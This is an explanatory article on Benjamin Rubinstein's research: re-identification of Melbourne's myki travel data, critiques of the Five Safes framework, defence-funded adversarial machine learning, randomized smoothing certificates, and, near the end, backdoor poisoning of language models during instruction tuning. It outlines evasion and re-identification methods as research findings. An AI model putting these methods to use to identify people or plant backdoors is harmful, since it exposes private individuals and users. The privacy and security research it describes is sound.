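Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague opposed the bill mainly because they thought it would stop people who report flaws but not those who exploit them. An insurer, for instance, could link the Medicare records to a copy of its own files with the names removed, draw its conclusions, delete the Medicare data, and then reattach the names. They supported punishing deliberate misuse of data, and in 2018 proposed two years in prison, the same as the bill's maximum, and a lifetime ban on access. They wanted the law to distinguish people who do harm from people who explain why a protection failed, which the bill did poorly.

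### Melbourne's travel cards

In July 2018 Public Transport Victoria gave a data science contest three years of records from myki, the card passengers use to touch on and off Melbourne's trains, trams and buses. Anyone could download the file, which covered nearly two billion events from 15,184,336 cards. The agency had replaced the card numbers, but each card kept the same replacement number throughout, so its whole travel history remained linked.

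In *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2019) first looked for their own cards. One of Rubinstein's rush-hour trips, timed to the second, matched 48 cards, and adding another trip left only his. Once they had Culnane's card, they could use it to find people who had travelled with him, such as Peter Tonoli, a colleague who had once caught a tram with him after a seminar. Four cards had touched on at about the same time as Culnane's, and they found Tonoli's by ruling out two concession cards and one that had hardly been used. An abusive former partner who remembered one shared trip could find a person's card in the same way.

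They also identified a stranger, Anthony Carbines, with his permission. Carbines, a state member of parliament, often tweeted about his train journeys, and 18 of his tweets matched the record of a single card. The data gave each card's type, which made the search easier, but three of the tweets would have been enough to identify him without it. Of the 74 card types, one marked state parliamentarians and another the federal police. Asylum seekers had their own type too, as *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes in a case study of the release.

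To see how typical this was, the team picked random events from each card and checked whether any other card shared them. Over a year of data, two exact times singled out more than 90% of cards. In a single week, three events singled out more than half of cards when the team knew the stop and the hour, but only about 30% when they knew the stop and the day. The team concluded that about three dated events identify a complete stranger. That was true of Carbines, but the one-week figures suggest that the claim is too strong as a general rule when only the dates are known, not the times.

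The Victorian regulator, OVIC, agreed with them. In *Disclosure of myki travel information* (2019), its deputy commissioner found that the records were personal information and that Public Transport Victoria had broken two privacy principles, seriously enough for a compliance notice. Experts from Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, had also found a high risk that someone could identify some passengers. OVIC admitted that its own guidance could have been better. Public Transport Victoria maintained that there had been "no breach or contravention", according to IAPP's *PTV found in breach of state data protection law*.

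The regulators disagreed even though Victoria's legal test is close to the federal one. One likely reason is that the myki file seems to have included every metropolitan train and tram trip, so a unique match there is much harder to dismiss as a coincidence than a match in a 10% sample.

### Consent, published methods and the Five Safes

In *The Limitations of De-Identification*, written for the regulator OVIC, the team explains why its advice depends on how much a dataset reveals about each person. Alongside the patient records, the government had published national totals for each medical service. A former prime minister's heart operation, which was in the news, is easy to find in those totals because it was the only one of its kind for that month, state and age group, but finding it reveals nothing new. If his record had been in the 10% sample, someone could have used the same operation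 to find three decades of his medical bills.

Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague want informed consent, which people can withdraw, for detailed individual records. They would let approved researchers study these records only in secure, offline facilities that log everything the researchers do. For public release, they recommend totals protected by differential privacy, using a method that is open to inspection and that independent experts have checked first.

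New South Wales had already done much of this. In 2016 its transport agency published data from its travel card, Opal, as counts of passengers for each place and quarter-hour, with differential privacy applied. The agency paid the team to examine the release before publication, and they judged the protection sufficient but suggested a stronger version for next time. Nobody can follow a journey through the Opal data, however, which would rule out some useful research.

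They worry more about data that never becomes public. Banks, telephone companies and pharmacy data firms share records they describe as de-identified, and outsiders cannot check that claim.

Australian agencies mostly manage these risks with the Five Safes, a framework for assessing whether a project, the people on it, the data, the setting and the outputs are each safe. Its supporters treat the five as controls that can be adjusted separately, so if the data has to stay detailed, an agency can compensate by vetting the researchers more strictly and having them work in a locked room.

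In *Not fit for Purpose*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) call the framework a house of cards because one failure undermines the other controls. A dishonest researcher, for example, can misdescribe the project, photograph the screen of a remote system and smuggle out results. They also object that the framework sets no standard for "safe", doesn't require anyone to reassess a risk that grows as other data appears, and gives strong technical protections no priority over weak ones. Two years earlier, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague had suggested renaming it the "Five Risks", so that officials would look for ways a release could fail.

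The complaint about missing standards is the most convincing, since an agency can follow the framework and still call almost anything safe. The argument that the controls depend on one another is a weaker reason to abandon the framework, because the team's own plan for secure facilities also combines vetted people, a controlled setting and regular audits. OVIC drew nearly the opposite lesson from myki, criticising the agency for relying too much on the safety of the data and too little on the other "safes".

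## Defence-funded research and the limits of robustness guarantees

Since 2017, Australia's Department of Defence has funded part of Rubinstein's research on how attackers can manipulate learning systems. During this period he also criticised other government agencies over published data. He had earlier received a smaller grant from the Future of Life Institute, which tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm.

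### A tool for testing learning systems

The Future of Life Institute awarded Rubinstein $98,532 in its 2015 round of AI safety grants, which Elon Musk and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy funded. The money was for software that companies and government agencies could run against their own models. The institute's *Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) lists usable tools as a key output.

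The tool would have treated an attack as a search. Given a model and an input, it would calculate how the model's output responds to a small change in each feature, adjust the input in the most damaging direction, and repeat until the model made a mistake. A similar search would find damaging changes to training data. Both searches would use automatic differentiation, which calculates rates of change from a program's own code, so nobody would have to redo the mathematics for each new model.

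In September 2016 Rubinstein told the Future of Life Institute that existing tests were too theoretical and required too much mathematics from security staff. He compared his tool to someone walking around a castle looking for holes in the walls. The tool wouldn't rebuild the castle, and he didn't expect it to remove the attacker's advantage of needing only one way in. He also said that when a learning system receives data unlike any it has seen, "there's no guarantee that it's going to work."

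Rubinstein doesn't seem to have released the tool. His group built a demonstration that altered a picture of one face until a recognition program misidentified it as another. But the University of Melbourne's *Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, a record of the grant from 2015 to 2018, lists two papers and no software. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists no publications from the grant, though the project was only about halfway through.

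One of the two papers, *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017), tested the kind of attack that the tool would have automated. It studied a support vector machine that scores an input by its similarity to training examples. A setting called γ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. When γ is high enough, scores barely change between two categories, so an attacker who moves an input step by step down the slope of the score gets stuck. On handwritten digits, raising γ from 0.01 to 0.125 cut the success rate for disguising a 3 as a 4 from 100% to 14.8%, while accuracy on unaltered digits stayed at 99.5%.

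Han and Rubinstein also found a way around this simple defence when the classifier had to tell all ten digits apart. Their new attack lowers the ratio of the current category's score to the runner-up's, so the input has to become more like another category as well as less like its own. Against models with a γ of 0.5, the old attack worked about 24% of the time and the new one every time. On a second collection of digits, the success rate rose from 38.2% to 71.2%. An attacker without access to the model could train a substitute on similar data, and attacks built on the substitute still worked about two-thirds of the time.

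Open Philanthropy, which contributed $1,186,000 to the grant round, later worried that some proposals addressed AI safety only in name and continued work the researchers would have done anyway. It mostly avoided naming projects. Rubinstein's project followed directly from his Berkeley research, but it also dealt with reliability, which Open Philanthropy considered one of the problems worth solving.

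### Contracts with Defence

Rubinstein's profile at the University of Melbourne lists a 2017 research contract called "Adversarial Machine Learning for Cyber". The Defence department's Next Generation Technologies Fund paid for the project, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning for Cyber-Security* (Abraham, de Vel and Montague, 2018), which set out the project's plan. Tamas Abraham, Olivier de Vel and Paul Montague all worked for the Defence Science and Technology Group (DST Group), the department's research arm. Abraham and Montague were in its cyber assurance branch, and de Vel was its principal scientist for cyber. The research team therefore included the funder's staff as well as people from Melbourne, Swinburne University and Data61.

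The project was about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. In the planned application, the program defends a computer network. It receives data on which machines are vulnerable or compromised and can patch a machine, isolate it, move its services elsewhere or do nothing. It is rewarded for keeping critical services running and penalised for shutting down non-critical ones. Without that penalty, the best strategy would be to switch off everything non-critical at the first sign of trouble. The researchers wanted to know how an attacker could mislead such a program, and how to build one that kept working under attack.

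Abraham and colleagues had evidence that attackers already used such methods. VirusTotal is a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus scanners. The researcher Brandon Dixon found hacking groups in its logs that submitted malware, changed a few lines and resubmitted it until no scanner caught it. Rubinstein's Berkeley group had studied this kind of trial and error in theory when it counted how many test messages an attacker needs.

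In 2018 Rubinstein, Yi Han, the three DST Group scientists and four others published a paper on reinforcement learning for network defence. The paper almost certainly came from this contract.

His profile also lists a 2025 contract, "Adversarial Reinforcement Learning: Attacks and Defences", without naming a funder. The funder is most likely Defence. Montague, still at DST Group, co-wrote Rubinstein's 2025 papers on attacking and defending reinforcement learning. In another 2025 paper, *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues thank DST Group for support through the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator, a Defence innovation programme.

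### CATCH

The largest of these projects, CATCH (Cybersecurity Assurance for Teams of Computers and Humans), began in 2021. It brought together three Australian universities (Melbourne, Macquarie and Newcastle) and four in the United States (Wisconsin–Madison, Carnegie Mellon, Penn State and the University of California San Diego). Rubinstein was the principal investigator for the Australian side. According to the Building 4.0 CRC, the team had 16 experts.

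Each country's defence department paid for its own side of the project. Tkacik (2021) reports in *Studying Human-Bot Teams* that the US Department of Defense chose the project as one of 25 winners from 298 proposals. The army, air force and navy research offices ran that competition together, and it is unclear which of them paid for CATCH. Australia's money again came from the Next Generation Technologies Fund. The three Australian universities shared $3 million, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter.

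The researchers wanted to know how people and automated defenders can work together. Security analysts have too many logs and alerts to read, so software filters them first. Analysts who trust the filter too much will miss attacks that fool it, while those who trust it too little will check everything again and save no time. The team planned to study how trust forms, how people and software combine information to reach a decision, and what happens when an opponent adapts to those decisions.

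In Macquarie University's *US-Australia research partnership to enable AI bot and human teamwork* (2021), Rubinstein said he expected the work to produce "human-friendly explanations of AI decisions", new defences for machine learning, and mathematical accounts of how people make decisions in teams with AI bots. At least one new defence probably came out of CATCH. In 2023 Rubinstein published a method for protecting sequence classifiers, with Lujo Bauer of the Carnegie Mellon team among his co-authors. The method provides certified robustness, which has been a large part of the Melbourne group's work in recent years.

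### How randomized smoothing works

Certified robustness means there is a proof that a model's output cannot change, or can change only by a limited amount, under any tampering below a stated size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Han and Rubinstein's adjustment to γ, by contrast, stopped one attack but failed against the next.

Randomized smoothing can certify almost any classifier. Suppose the input is an image. The program makes many copies, adds fresh Gaussian noise (random errors that follow a bell curve) with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. Let pA be the share of copies that receive the winning label and pB the share that receive the runner-up. The answer is then the same for every image within a distance

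R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

of the original. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the area to its left. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance d, the winner's share can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ turns a point on the curve back into a share. In the example, a shift of 0.3 can cut the winner's share from 90% to about 75%. A shift of 0.64 can cut it to 50%, where the runner-up could tie.

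In practice the program estimates pA and pB from a sample of noisy copies, using a cautiously low value for pA and a high one for pB. The guarantee then holds with high probability rather than certainty. More noise gives a larger radius only if the classifier can still recognise the image. If σ doubles to 1 but pA and pB become 0.6 and 0.4, the radius shrinks to about 0.25.

Gaussian noise makes no sense for text or the bytes of a program, so the 2023 method deletes random parts of the sequence instead. It measures tampering by the number of edits.

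Rubinstein's group has also worked on certificates against poisoning. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) studied programs that learn from records of past decisions instead of by trial and error, which exposes them to anyone who can edit the records. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) had provided the first certificates for this kind of learning in general.

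Differential privacy is one way to get such a guarantee, because it limits how much any record can affect the result. Suppose a training procedure with ε = 0.1 chooses action A with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1. If an attacker changes k records, A's probability can fall no lower than 0.9e^(−0.1k), and B's can rise no higher than 0.1e^(0.1k). A therefore remains more likely than B after any ten changes, which is very few in a dataset of a million records, but eleven might reverse the order.

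### When rounding breaks a proof

These proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In two papers, published in 2022 and 2024, Jiankai Jin, Olga Ohrimenko and Rubinstein found that rounding can break guarantees of privacy and of robustness. Eleanor McMurtry co-wrote the first paper.

Privacy can fail because a computer can store only certain numbers. If a program adds noise to a true value of 10, rounding may let it produce some outputs that it could not produce from 11. Anyone who sees one of those outputs can rule out 11. Such an output violates differential privacy at any ε, because e^ε times zero is zero.

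A robustness certificate can fail because the program that calculates its radius rounds numbers. If the calculated radius is slightly larger than the true one, an attacker may find an input in the gap that changes the answer. The gap is normally tiny, so defenders usually face more serious problems, but a proof should have no exceptions. Programmers can avoid the problem by rounding every step in the cautious direction, which makes the software slower and harder to write.

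### Why a certificate may not make a model secure

The position paper is a broader criticism, and it carries some weight because the same group has spent years trying to improve certificates.

Cullen and colleagues first point out that a certificate doesn't show whether the model's answer is right. Suppose an attacker has already altered a picture of a stop sign so that 90% of its noisy copies are classified as "speed limit". With the numbers above, the program will certify the wrong answer with a radius of 0.64. A more extreme example is a classifier that ignores its input, giving one label 75% of the time and another 25% of the time. If σ is 0.5, it would certify every image with a radius of about 0.34. Cullen and colleagues conclude that an operator can reliably act only on a missing certificate.

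Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who knows that no change smaller than 0.64 will work can skip those and start with larger ones. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. That should help when a company runs the model on its own servers, but anyone with a copy of the model can calculate the certificate.

Another weakness is that the guarantee depends on how the defender measures distance. The paper includes a theorem for converting a certificate from one measure to another. If an attacker changes every value in an image with d values, a radius of R in straight-line distance guarantees protection only for changes of up to R/√d per value. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels and a radius of 0.64, that is about 0.023 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and the same radius,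 it is about 0.0017, less than half a step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Few people would notice a change several times that size. Slightly rotating or shifting a picture can also take it far outside the radius. Certificates against altered inputs don't cover backdoors or theft of the model.

Cullen and colleagues then discuss what a buyer would need to know. Smoothing runs the model many times, although it can do so in parallel. The main alternative tracks how far each layer's output could move, usually in a single pass, but it needs a lot of memory and special training. Researchers rarely compare the computing demands of the two methods, and they test mostly on a few standard image collections. A radius of 2 means little to someone who doesn't know how far apart ordinary inputs are in their own data.

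In the paper, Cullen and colleagues worry mainly that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to neglect other protections, so that certificates become "security theater". This claim about behaviour is plausible, but they cite no study of operators who did so. Their closest evidence is research on how people understand promises of differential privacy.

They acknowledge the obvious reply that some protection is better than none. A stronger reply is that certificates are useful for testing a model before anyone relies on it. Suppose a model classifies 700 of 1,000 test images correctly and certifies each of those answers to a radius of at least 0.5. An attacker who stays within that distance cannot push the model's accuracy on the test below 70%. This calculation requires the correct answers, which a test set includes.

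The point about certified wrong answers therefore counts against using certificates to screen live inputs, but not against using them to compare models. The objections about distance and test data are harder to answer. The 70% figure applies in practice only if real inputs resemble the test images and real attackers keep to the measure of distance the defender chose.

### Language models and AI safety

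Rubinstein's recent work on language models returns to poisoning. A backdoor is a response that an attacker plants through training data, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. *TUBA*, a 2025 paper he co-wrote, examines whether backdoors carry over between languages when an attacker plants them during instruction tuning, the stage at which developers train a model on example requests and good responses. If they do, checking the English examples isn't enough to protect English-speaking users, because the tampering could be in another language. He had already worked on poisoning across languages in a 2021 paper on machine translation, where the attacker tampers with the pairs of matching sentences that a system learns from.

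A 2026 paper is about unlearning, or removing the influence of particular material from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. It covers whether unlearning in one language transfers to others and whether it can be reversed. Both questions matter for privacy, because removing someone's personal details from a model's English answers does little to protect them if the model still gives those details out in Spanish, or if a little more training brings them back.

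Rubinstein's public statements about the dangers of AI are mostly about security. In 2016 he talked about attackers who fool malware filters and face recognition, and in 2021 about defending networks. In the 2025 position paper, he and his co-authors wrote that the risks from adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) will grow as more systems worth attacking use AI. They also use the term "alignment issue" for the gap between how researchers present certificates and what certificates can do. In AI safety, alignment usually means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Rubinstein discusses neither that problem nor the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe in any of these statements. His grant from the Future of Life Institute and his title of Professor in AI Safety are not evidence of his views on either.
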